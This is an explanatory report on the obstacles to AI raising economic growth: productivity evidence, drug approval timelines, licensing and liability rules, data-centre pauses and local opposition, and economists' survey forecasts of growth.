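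Another survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), is somewhat more optimistic. It covered nearly 750 US corporate executives, and reported gains exceeded 2% in finance and highly skilled services, according to a Czech summary in Patria.cz's *Víkendář*. But *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze and colleagues, 2026) calls the use of AI "widespread but shallow" and finds that measured gains lag behind those executives perceive. Firms that had not invested in AI cited outdated technology, unskilled staff, fear of data misuse and doubts about what AI can do. A better model might settle those doubts, but it would do less about outdated technology.

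The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can help, such as accounting and teaching, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their working time on average. Yet the records, which don't depend on executives' impressions, showed effects on earnings and employment close to zero as of 2024, for individual workers and for whole workplaces.

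This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not change pay or jobs much in Denmark. It is weaker evidence about output, because a teacher who prepares lessons faster may teach better ones, or go home earlier, for the same pay. The data also end before companies had agents that could carry out long tasks.

### Productivity in the national figures

The Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues found only a small effect of AI on American productivity growth. It reviews evidence from many sources, so it has no experiment or comparison group of its own. The paper came out in November 2026, but Carollo and colleagues did most of the analysis by June, too early to cover the agents that companies adopted in the second half of the year.

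Data on individual industries show a similar pattern. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a few industries account for most of the rise in productivity since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have grown faster, but this explains little of the overall rise. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) groups industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but this was also true before generative AI. If AI were now making a large difference, the gap between the groups should be widening, and so far there is no clear sign of this.

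Productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* notes that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is fairly low. This raises the national average even if no worker becomes more productive. The article estimated productivity growth of about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below the long-run average. It appeared before the upward revision that persuaded Imas that AI was starting to have an effect.

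### How large task gains fit with small totals

Gains are much larger in experiments on single tasks. In one by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), about 450 professionals did short writing tasks, and half of them, chosen at random, got access to ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work about 18% better. Because access was random, ChatGPT very likely caused the difference. But each task was self-contained, with clear instructions and no colleagues to wait for.

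The small totals are consistent with these results. Suppose AI cuts the time a task takes by a quarter, and people use it in 6% of their working hours. Without AI, that work would have taken 8% of their hours, so they save about 2% of their time. If they spend half of the saved time on more work, output rises by about 1%, or roughly 0.3 percentage points a year over the three years from the launch of ChatGPT to November 2025. This is within the 0.25 to 0.5 points that Realtid reports for AI's contribution to productivity growth, and small enough to be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

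Even the 40% time saving from the writing experiment would raise output by only about 2% in this calculation. This may overstate the gain, because researchers tend to choose tasks that suit AI and workers spend some of the saved time reviewing its work. Before the change at the insurance office, the saved time produced no extra output because the summary writers had nothing else to do.

A large gain for the whole economy would require people to use AI for much more of their work. If they used it for half of all working hours, the same assumptions would give a gain of about 8%. Reorganisation also affects how much work AI can do, because a company has to give an agent access to its systems and authority to act before the agent can take over much of the work.

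### A faster spread than electricity

AI has spread much faster than electricity did, which is a good reason to doubt that firms will need forty years to reorganise around it. However, comparing the 41% of workers who use AI with the 5% of factory power that was electric in 1900 would exaggerate the difference. The 41% includes anyone who uses AI at all, so the share of working hours spent using AI is a closer match for electricity's share of factory power.

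On that basis, AI had reached about 6% three years after ChatGPT, whereas motors took some 17 years from their first use in a factory to reach about 5%. AI was therefore nearly six times as fast. Motors then took another twenty years to reach half. If AI remained that much faster, it would take three or four years and reach half by about 2029.

But the first few per cent are the easiest for AI, because a worker can open a chatbot without asking anybody, while a factory had to buy and connect a motor. The next stage requires more of the changes the insurance office had to make, and there is no evidence yet that companies make them six times as fast as they used to. The software company that roughly doubled its output of code changes shows that a firm can change quickly, though its conditions were unusually favourable.

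### AI that helps to reorganise

AI can do some of the work of redesigning an office around it, which electric motors could not do for a factory. It can write software that connects two old systems, draft new procedures and train staff. Soto and colleagues describe integration with a firm's own systems as a fixed cost that is often high and hard to observe, and AI could well reduce it.

If AI did half of the redesign in the insurance example, the six people might finish in one year instead of two. The office would then make up for its lost claims by the end of year 2 instead of year 4. The time might not halve, though, if the slowest part is persuading managers to give up control over payments or waiting for a contract to expire.

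The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal and points the other way. The consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that it was getting a rush of business from companies trying to work out what to do with AI. AlixPartners has an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic does not, and its filing for a stock-market listing cites "The natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. Neither statement shows how much faster firms would reorganise with better models. Researchers could measure this by giving some firms AI help with redesign and comparing how long they took with how long other firms took.

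### New firms in place of old ones

An economy can also reorganise without its existing firms changing. A new firm has no old procedures to replace, so it can build its work around AI from the start and take customers from rivals that are slower to adapt.

The Indian Express' *For one small business, AI was key to a quick start* describes Here Now Health, which provides mental health care to foster children. Its founder used AI to write a business plan and prepare her pitch to investors. The company launched in January 2025 and now has 16 employees and certification in three American states. This is only one successful company, so it cannot show how often AI determines whether a new business succeeds.

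Broader evidence is suggestive at best. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms are more likely to use AI, and note that Americans have been starting businesses at a much higher rate since 2021. AI cannot have caused that rise, which began before ChatGPT, but it may have contributed to the further rise since early 2025. Their survey also leaves out firms that do not exist yet, so its forecasts could miss much of the effect.

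Even successful new firms would take years to noticeably raise national productivity. If they produced 50% more per worker than old firms, employed 1% of the workforce and doubled that share every two years, they would raise national output by 0.5% at the start, 2% after four years and 16% after ten. The doubling would be hard to sustain in fields such as banking and hospitals, where newcomers need a lot of capital and their customers' trust.

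### Gains that official figures may miss

If statisticians are missing most of the gains, firms may have got further than the productivity figures suggest. The J-curve is one way this can happen. Soto and colleagues add that in many services, statisticians calculate output from revenue. If a translation agency uses AI to do twice as many translations at half the price, its revenue stays the same, and so does its measured output unless statisticians correctly record the fall in price.

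AI's contribution can also appear in the figures for a different industry from the one using it. An insurer that subscribes to an AI service counts the fee as a running cost, so the gain may appear partly in the AI company's output. Official figures could still include the gain, but economists would not find all of it in the figures for insurance. Patria.cz reports that AI subscriptions of this kind are typical.

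These measurement problems are real, but they probably do not hide large gains from AI. The surveys of executives, which do not depend on official price indexes, also find small gains. Like national figures, sales per employee can fail to reflect better quality and lower prices, but executives would probably notice if AI were already letting their staff do far more work. Mismeasurement also does not explain why people used AI in so few of their working hours.

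## Laws, approvals and physical construction

A hospital that has redesigned its work around AI may still be unable to use it, because the law requires a doctor's signature or no insurer will cover the AI's mistakes. Its AI supplier may also be waiting for a power line. No single firm can remove delays like these. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023) points to regulation and complicated physical work as obstacles in housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up over a third of American GDP.

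### Approval before use

Drug regulators let a company sell a new medicine only after trials in people have shown that it is safe and works. This rule has prevented serious harm. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, nearly all outside the United States.

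But the process is slow. Steven Paul and colleagues, at the drug company Eli Lilly, published these typical figures in 2010:

| Stage | Time | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Tests in laboratories and animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase I, for safety in a small group | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase II, the first real test in patients | 2.5 years | 34% |
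| Phase III, a large confirming trial | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% |

A successful drug takes 13.5 years to reach the market, and only about 12% of drugs that enter Phase I get there. These figures may be optimistic, since an industry study of 2011 to 2020 found a success rate of about 8% and an average of 10.5 years for the trials and review alone.

AI has already shortened the first stage. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. This took about 18 months, according to the company's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026). Replacing the table's 4.5 years with 18 months reduces the total to 10.5 years, and nine years would remain even if AI found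 the molecule instantly.

Rentosertib's schedule fits this estimate. The company had the molecule by early 2021, so the work must have begun around mid-2019. Phase III started in September 2026, and the trial's lead investigator told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take another three to four years under favourable conditions. That would make ten or eleven years from the start of the work to approval.

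### Better odds in trials

AI might also pick molecules that fail less often. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80 to 90% of molecules from companies built around AI passed Phase I and about 40% passed Phase II.

A higher success rate does not make a successful drug arrive any sooner, but it reduces the number of failures along the way. To see how much this matters, suppose a laboratory tries one molecule at a time and starts again from the beginning after each failure. The average wait for an approval is then the average length of an attempt divided by the chance of success. Without AI this is 9 years divided by 0.117, or 77 years. (An average attempt takes only 9 years because most drugs fail early. The calculation ignores failures before Phase I.)

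| Case | Time for a successful drug | Chance of approval from Phase I | Average wait, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.5 years | 12% | 77 years |
| AI finds the molecule in 18 months | 10.5 years | 12% | 51 years |
| The same, with 85% passing Phase I and 40% Phase II | 10.5 years | 22% | 34 years |
| The same, with 80% passing Phase II | 10.5 years | 43% | 20 years |

Drug companies test many molecules at once, so nobody waits 77 years. They need an average of eight or nine drugs in trials to get one approval without AI, but would need only about five at the success rates reported with it. AI could roughly double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials, but the first would still take a decade.

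However, the evidence for better odds is thin. ProMarket notes that the analysis covered only about two dozen molecules and describes the Phase II result as ordinary for the industry. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the research firm PitchBook sees a 40% success rate as an improvement on the current industry average of 29%, but PitchBook counts only ten completed trials by AI-focused companies. With four successes in ten trials, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

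### The latest trial results

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in the Phase II trial of rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3. The result is promising for a disease that normally gets worse, but the trial had only 71 patients, and only about 18 of them were assigned to take 60 milligrams once a day. The target for Phase III is 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics.

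A psoriasis pill called zasocitinib is closer to approval. In Phase III, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to its owner, Takeda, and the FDA should decide in the first quarter of 2027. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that in a direct comparison, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% on a similar pill already on sale. But its designers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules, so it is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug.

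Better drug-design software has not removed the need for safety trials. Schrödinger, the software company that helped to design zasocitinib, stopped developing another drug in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment, according to IntuitionLabs.

### Faster trials and reviews

Regulators can shorten their own reviews. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, under which it aims to finish a review in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. That would reduce the total time to approval from 10.5 years to a little under ten.

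Researchers spend most of the remaining time observing patients. Each patient in the rentosertib trial takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, because the researchers want to measure how much lung capacity people lose in a year. AI might help them recruit patients sooner or find a blood test that predicts the outcome earlier. But they would first have to show that the test predicts the outcome, which also takes long trials.

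Covid vaccines show how much faster the process can be. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to the first volunteers in April 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use that December. The companies overlapped the phases of their trials and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The infection was also so common that a trial of about 44,000 people produced a result within months, an advantage that few other drug trials have.

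### Licences that reserve work for people

In many professions, the law allows only licensed people to do certain work. An AI system can't hold the licence, even if it can do the work.

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. Licensed therapists may use it for administrative work, but it may not make treatment decisions or counsel patients by itself. The law protects people in distress from dangerous advice, but it also protects therapists from a very cheap competitor and leaves people who cannot afford a therapist with less help. The ban has no end date, so it could block AI therapy permanently, however good the systems become.

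In January 2026, Utah instead began to let a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, so the state can learn how often the system is wrong before the checks end. It could not learn this under a ban.

A case from legal services shows why licensing rules are hard to judge. In early 2023 a company called DoNotPay planned to have a chatbot tell a defendant what to say in traffic court. Its founder said the company dropped the plan after bar officials threatened him with prosecution. The following year the Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" was as good as a human one, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. The licensing rules had probably kept a poor product out of court, but they would have kept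 out a good one too.

Workers can also protect their jobs without a licence. The Gradient essay quotes a journalist who observed that London Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median, although technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades. But converting the old lines would cost billions of pounds, so the drivers' resistance is not the only reason they haven't been replaced.

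### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a useful test because the same company, Waymo, has tried to introduce much the same cars under different rules.

| City | Main rule | Driverless rides for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | The company certifies that its cars can obey traffic law | From October 2020 |
| San Francisco | Two state agencies must give permits | Paid rides from August 2023 |
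| Austin | A 2017 state law stopped cities from banning them | From March 2025 |
| New York | A human driver must be in the car | None by early 2026 |

Rules were not the main obstacle to driverless taxis in Austin. Texas passed a law allowing them in 2017, but Austin got them almost eight years later, after San Francisco, because the cars were not ready in 2017 and Waymo then chose to expand elsewhere first.

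California's rules added some time to Waymo's expansion into San Francisco. The company applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides there and got permission in August 2023, about eight months later. This accounts for only part of the gap of almost three years between its driverless launches in Phoenix and in San Francisco, where the streets are steeper and busier.

New York's rule is a much stronger obstacle, because no improvement in the cars can satisfy it. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature.

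Delays in allowing driverless cars may have led to deaths. Waymo's researchers compared about 57 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Waymo has an obvious interest in this result, and its cars do not yet drive everywhere people do. If the result is even roughly right, requiring a human driver for safety now makes some streets more dangerous.

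### Liability for harm

Even where the law allows AI, the cost of compensating people it harms can discourage its use. Suppose a hospital's doctors make 200 harmful mistakes a year when reading scans, and an AI system would make 100. Patients win compensation for 5% of the doctors' mistakes but would win it for 20% of the AI's, because the software records everything it does. If each case costs $500,000, the hospital pays $5 million a year with doctors and would pay $10 million with AI, even though the AI would make half as many harmful mistakes.

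These figures are invented, but Brookings (2026) reports that firms often hesitate to expand their use of AI where mistakes carry legal or safety risks. Insurers are also uneasy, and since January 2026 standard contract wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The European Union, by contrast, has extended its strict product liability to software, including AI, for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. This gives victims a clearer claim and suppliers a reason to be careful, but it may also keep some suppliers out of the EU market.

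A supplier can also accept the liability itself. In 2018 the FDA authorised an AI test for diabetic eye disease that needs no doctor to interpret the images, and its maker took responsibility for the test's mistakes. Yet Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 uses of such tests up to mid-2023 in a large database of American insurance claims, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. Even with liability settled, clinics had to buy a camera, and the test had no standard billing code until 2021.

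### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, decide who gets a loan or form part of a medical device. Suppliers must manage risks, check their data, keep detailed records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI inside regulated products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

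The duties have not begun, so nobody has measured their cost. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5 to 9% of the system's price, which would rarely stop a useful product. But a company without a quality management system would also have to set one up, which would cost €193,000 to €330,000. That is at most €3,300 per system for a supplier that sells a hundred, but more than the system is worth for a supplier that sells only one. The duties could therefore unintentionally protect large suppliers from small ones.

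The rules could also speed up adoption. A hospital that cannot judge an AI system may be more willing to buy one that meets a known standard, and it would spend less time on its own checks. Brookings makes this argument for shared rules in general but admits that the evidence so far is limited and mostly conceptual. The postponement delays both the cost and any gain in trust, and companies now have to plan for rules whose start date has already changed once.

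### The Texas pause

AI also needs data centres and electricity to run them, and in 2026 many Americans began to oppose both the buildings and their power use. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to audit data centres' use of power and water, their tax breaks and their effects on neighbours. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that no new data centres could connect to the state's main grid until the audit was complete. In September Abbott also stopped environmental permits for new data centres.

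Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the most the state has ever used at once, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres. The total greatly exaggerates real demand because developers often apply for more projects than they will build. In September the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the requests and placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top group, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. That is still nearly three quarters of the state's record demand. ERCOT excluded projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts from its first study.

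Texas had resumed environmental permits by 16 November, but by the end of that month there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. Regulators were due to discuss the audit on 17 December, four and a half months after the pause began. The pause could last much longer under Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the election on 3 November. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that she had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws.

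The pause may not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). If a quarter of new American capacity had to wait the full four and a half months, the national average delay would be about five weeks.

### Local opposition

In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres when Governor Hochul stopped new permits for those of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) notes that the largest data centres have not been going to New York anyway. The order could matter more as an example to other states, at least a dozen of which had already considered similar measures. None of those measures had got far, and Maine's governor had vetoed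 one.

A Gallup poll in March found that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), which calls many of the fears about water and energy disproven. People also object to noise and to higher electricity bills. The effect on bills depends partly on who pays to connect data centres to the grid, and Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract under which a data centre would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects it. If other customers no longer had to pay for new lines, some of the opposition might fade.

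Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The news service Heatmap counts only cancellations and found at least $260 billion worth by the end of September, about half of it in the preceding three months, according to Random Length News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

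Large technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. The loss from the $260 billion in cancelled projects is much less than a third of that, because companies would have spent the money over several years and a developer who loses one site often finds another. The search takes time, however, and about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 ended in cancellation.

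Developers could reduce the suspicion by being more open, but few seem willing. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers to the audit, and by 3 December only six had indicated they would agree.

### Permits and physical lead times

Permits account for only part of the wait for computing power; the rest is manufacturing and construction time, which no government can eliminate. The table gives rough figures, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

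| What the project is waiting for | Permit time | Physical time |
|---|---|---|
| A Texas grid connection during the pause | At least 4½ months | – |
| The data centre itself | Months | 1 to 2 years |
| A large transformer | – | About 2½ years |
| A new gas turbine | – | 3 to 7 years |
| SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona | About 17 years | About 3 years |

The delay a permit causes depends on whether other work can go on while the developer waits for it. Suppose a permit takes one year, construction two and delivery of a gas turbine five. If the developer orders the turbine on the first day, the data centre opens after five years, with or without the permit requirement. If the developer waits for the permit before ordering, it opens after six years, and abolishing the permit would save a year. Many developers will not risk ordering a turbine they may never be allowed to run,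 so an unpredictable permit can delay a project more than a slow one.

Some companies save time by building before they have permits, which can harm their neighbours. Tom's Hardware reports that 59 gas turbines without permits powered Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre, and that people living nearby in Mississippi complained of the pollution.

Memory chips have been scarce since late 2025. AI processors need a fast kind of memory that takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so prices have risen sharply for phones and computers too. New factories take years to build. Micron, the largest American manufacturer, announced factories in Idaho and New York within about a month of each other in 2022. It expected the Idaho factory to produce its first chips in 2027. It broke ground in New York only in January 2026, after a long environmental review, and expected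 production there around 2030. Micron also chose to prioritise Idaho, so the review explains only some of the three-year difference.

Nobody knows how much electricity AI will need. The International Energy Agency expected in 2025 that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity and more than double their use in 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that they would use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028. Power companies have to decide now on plants that will last for decades. They risk leaving finished data centres without power if they build too little, and making their other customers pay for unused plants if they build too much.

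### Whether money sweeps rules aside

Erdil and Besiroglu think the rewards from AI will be too large for regulators to resist. Ride-hailing is the best example in support of this view. Uber started in San Francisco in 2010, ignored an order to stop, and spread to other cities faster than officials could react. Passengers liked it and complained when cities tried to ban it. Most American states had legalised ride-hailing by 2017, and the price of a New York taxi licence fell from over $1 million in 2014 to less than $200,000 in 2018. But Uber left Denmark in 2017 because of a new taxi law and stayed away for about eight years.

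Housing is the best evidence that strong incentives to build don't always lead to fast approvals. A California state review in 2023 found that builders in San Francisco needed an average of 523 days to get a project approved and another 605 days to get building permits. A typical home there costs more than $1 million, so the incentive to build is strong. But current residents can vote and object to projects, while most of the people who would move into the new homes can't vote there yet.

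The Gradient essay notes that nuclear power's share of the world's energy has not grown since the 1990s, despite early hopes of electricity "too cheap to meter". Regulation is one reason, but new reactors have also been poor investments. The latest two in Georgia had all their main permits by 2012 and still opened seven years late, at more than twice the planned cost. The rewards of building reactors may have been too small to overcome any obstacles.

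Uber succeeded because it could start without permission, needed almost no construction, and had millions of customers before governments updated the rules. Chatbots that give medical or legal advice are in a similar position, since people already use them despite the licensing laws for professionals. Data centres are more like housing, since the neighbours put up with the noise while most of the benefits go elsewhere. But developers with money can still overcome local opposition. Hill County in Texas withdrew a one-year ban after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). Data centres can also be built in another state or country, whereas homes need to be near people's jobs, so local bans are more likely to raise the cost of computing than to limit the amount available.

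Drug companies have little chance of launching first and seeking legal permission later, as Uber did, because hospitals will not buy an unapproved drug and insurers will not pay for it. Even if governments abolished the approval rules, doctors would still want to know whether a drug works. For a disease that progresses slowly, finding out means giving the drug to patients and waiting.

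## How analysts weigh the obstacles against fast-transition models

Most economists who weigh these obstacles together expect AI to change growth only a little for decades. The best evidence of their views is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public forecast the US economy. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and took people about eight hours on average.

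The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and only about one in 40 ended up in the sample. They adjusted the economists' answers for region and experience, but people willing to spend a whole day forecasting AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of famous ones, such as Nobel Prize winners.

Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

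| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all that take up to five days | All of them, at least as well as any person |
| Research | Good literature reviews | Rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Load one in any American home as fast as a person | Clean up in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
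| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

Judging by METR's time horizons, AI may already have reached the slow scenario in software, though test tasks are tidier than freelance jobs. Economists may also have become more confident about AI during the survey. On a separate panel in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with a median of 10% in the main survey. (The 14% in the table is an average, which a few high answers pull up.)

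### Forecasts close to past growth

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in real GDP.

| | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

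The American economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year over the five years before the survey, so the main forecasts look like a continuation of the past. They are slightly higher than the growth of about 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect.

The 3.5% growth that economists expect in the late 2040s after rapid progress is surprisingly low. In that scenario, robots can do almost any household or factory job by 2030, and firms then have at least 15 years to adopt them. If slow diffusion were the only obstacle, much of the gain should have arrived by then. One economist in the survey suggested that growth might surge in the early 2040s, while firms adopt AI, and fall back once most have. The survey covered only two five-year periods, so it would miss such a boom.

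The economists may also have kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, because respondents entered their forecasts next to a prominent graph of historical growth. Or the economists may expect people to keep doing some work that machines could do, in which case weak links could hold growth down permanently.

The median forecasts are highly uncertain. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range for growth runs from 1% to 7%. Sixteen of 66 economists expected growth of at least 5% in that scenario even before 2030. At least two respondents, one of them an economist, included growth of −100% in their 80% ranges because they thought AI might cause a catastrophe.

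### The obstacles that economists name

The economists also explained their forecasts in writing. The researchers used a language model to find common themes in these explanations and checked the themes by hand. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth from very capable AI was that it would spread slowly and unevenly. Many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and the time it takes to build data centres.

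*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, adds that some economists expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in certain sectors. Several also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The historical record is a reasonable starting point, but it includes no country with robots that could do almost any job.

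People who forecast the highest growth mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh everything else. Economists of all kinds agreed that faster research was the most promising route to higher growth.

Some of the listed reasons, such as an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars, reduce growth with or without AI, so they are not obstacles to AI itself. A fairer measure of AI's effect is the difference in growth between the rapid and slow scenarios, which the economists forecast to be 1.3 percentage points in the late 2020s and 1.5 points in the late 2040s. This measure is still imperfect because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

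Deliberate pauses and the cost of checking AI's work are not among the main themes. The omission of checking is weak evidence about how much it matters, because the survey's definition of a capability partly excluded the problem. A capability counted only if AI could do the task about as reliably as a professional, and for no more than a professional's salary. An economist who expects unreliable AI would therefore give the rapid scenario a lower probability, rather than forecast lower growth within it. Some of the checking problem remains, because a hospital, for example, still has to verify that a system is reliable.

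### Whether the experts disagree about AI or about the economy

Published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity growth differ enormously. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year, and a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity can grow by more than 18% a year. Tom Cunningham surveyed such forecasts in 2025 and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Acemoglu considers tasks that AI can realistically take over soon, whereas Korinek models an economy in which AI can do nearly everything, so they could get these results even if they accepted much of the same economic theory.

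Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the people in their survey. They measure the total spread of possible growth rates by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and divide it into four parts. For economists, the shares are:

| Source of the spread | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% | 75% |
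| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16% | 19% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

By this measure, economists disagree roughly 50 times as much about the effects of AI as about its arrival. But most of the spread comes from each economist being very unsure what growth will be, rather than from disagreement between them.

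The figure of 50 exaggerates the difference. The economist at the 25th percentile gives rapid progress a 7% chance, and the one at the 75th gives it 20%. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth in the typical forecast, so this disagreement changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. Forecasts of growth in the rapid scenario run from 2.9% to 4.5% between the same percentiles. Because the scenario has only a 14% chance, that spread changes the overall forecast by about 0.22 points. Disagreement about the effects of rapid AI still matters more than disagreement about whether it arrives, but by less than a factor of two.

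The analysis also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, which account for about two thirds of the 16%. It therefore counts two economists as disagreeing about effects when one expects slow progress and the other expects moderate progress. It also does this when they agree completely about AI but disagree about immigration.

Comparing economists with different expectations of AI gives Karger and colleagues better support, because greater confidence in AI evidently does not lead most economists to expect much faster growth. Those who thought rapid progress relatively likely expected 3.3% growth before 2030 if it happened, while the more doubtful ones expected 3.5%. The economists on the February panel gave rapid progress a higher probability, yet their overall growth forecast was also 2.5%.

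The two studies can both be right because they compare different people. Cunningham compared forecasters who had very different AI in mind. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions. They concede that two people could still have imagined different systems, and that their sample may leave out the most extreme views about AI. Someone who expects AI in 2028 to surpass all of humanity combined would find even the rapid scenario too modest.

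### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades, partly because people will want evidence that AI works before they trust it with serious decisions. They give the example of a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases when outside researchers checked it at a large hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had spotted the infection first.

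The example counts partly against them, though. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the tool by the time outsiders tested it. A dangerous field can evidently adopt AI quickly when the AI is built into software that hospitals already have.

Their other main argument is that intelligence is different from power, so a brilliant system changes little if nobody gives it money, data or authority. They also doubt that superhuman intelligence would be much better than trained people at tasks that depend heavily on chance, such as predicting political events.

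### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei considers many of the same obstacles but reaches a very different forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He lists what would still slow it down: experiments that take a fixed time, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Even so, he expects it to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

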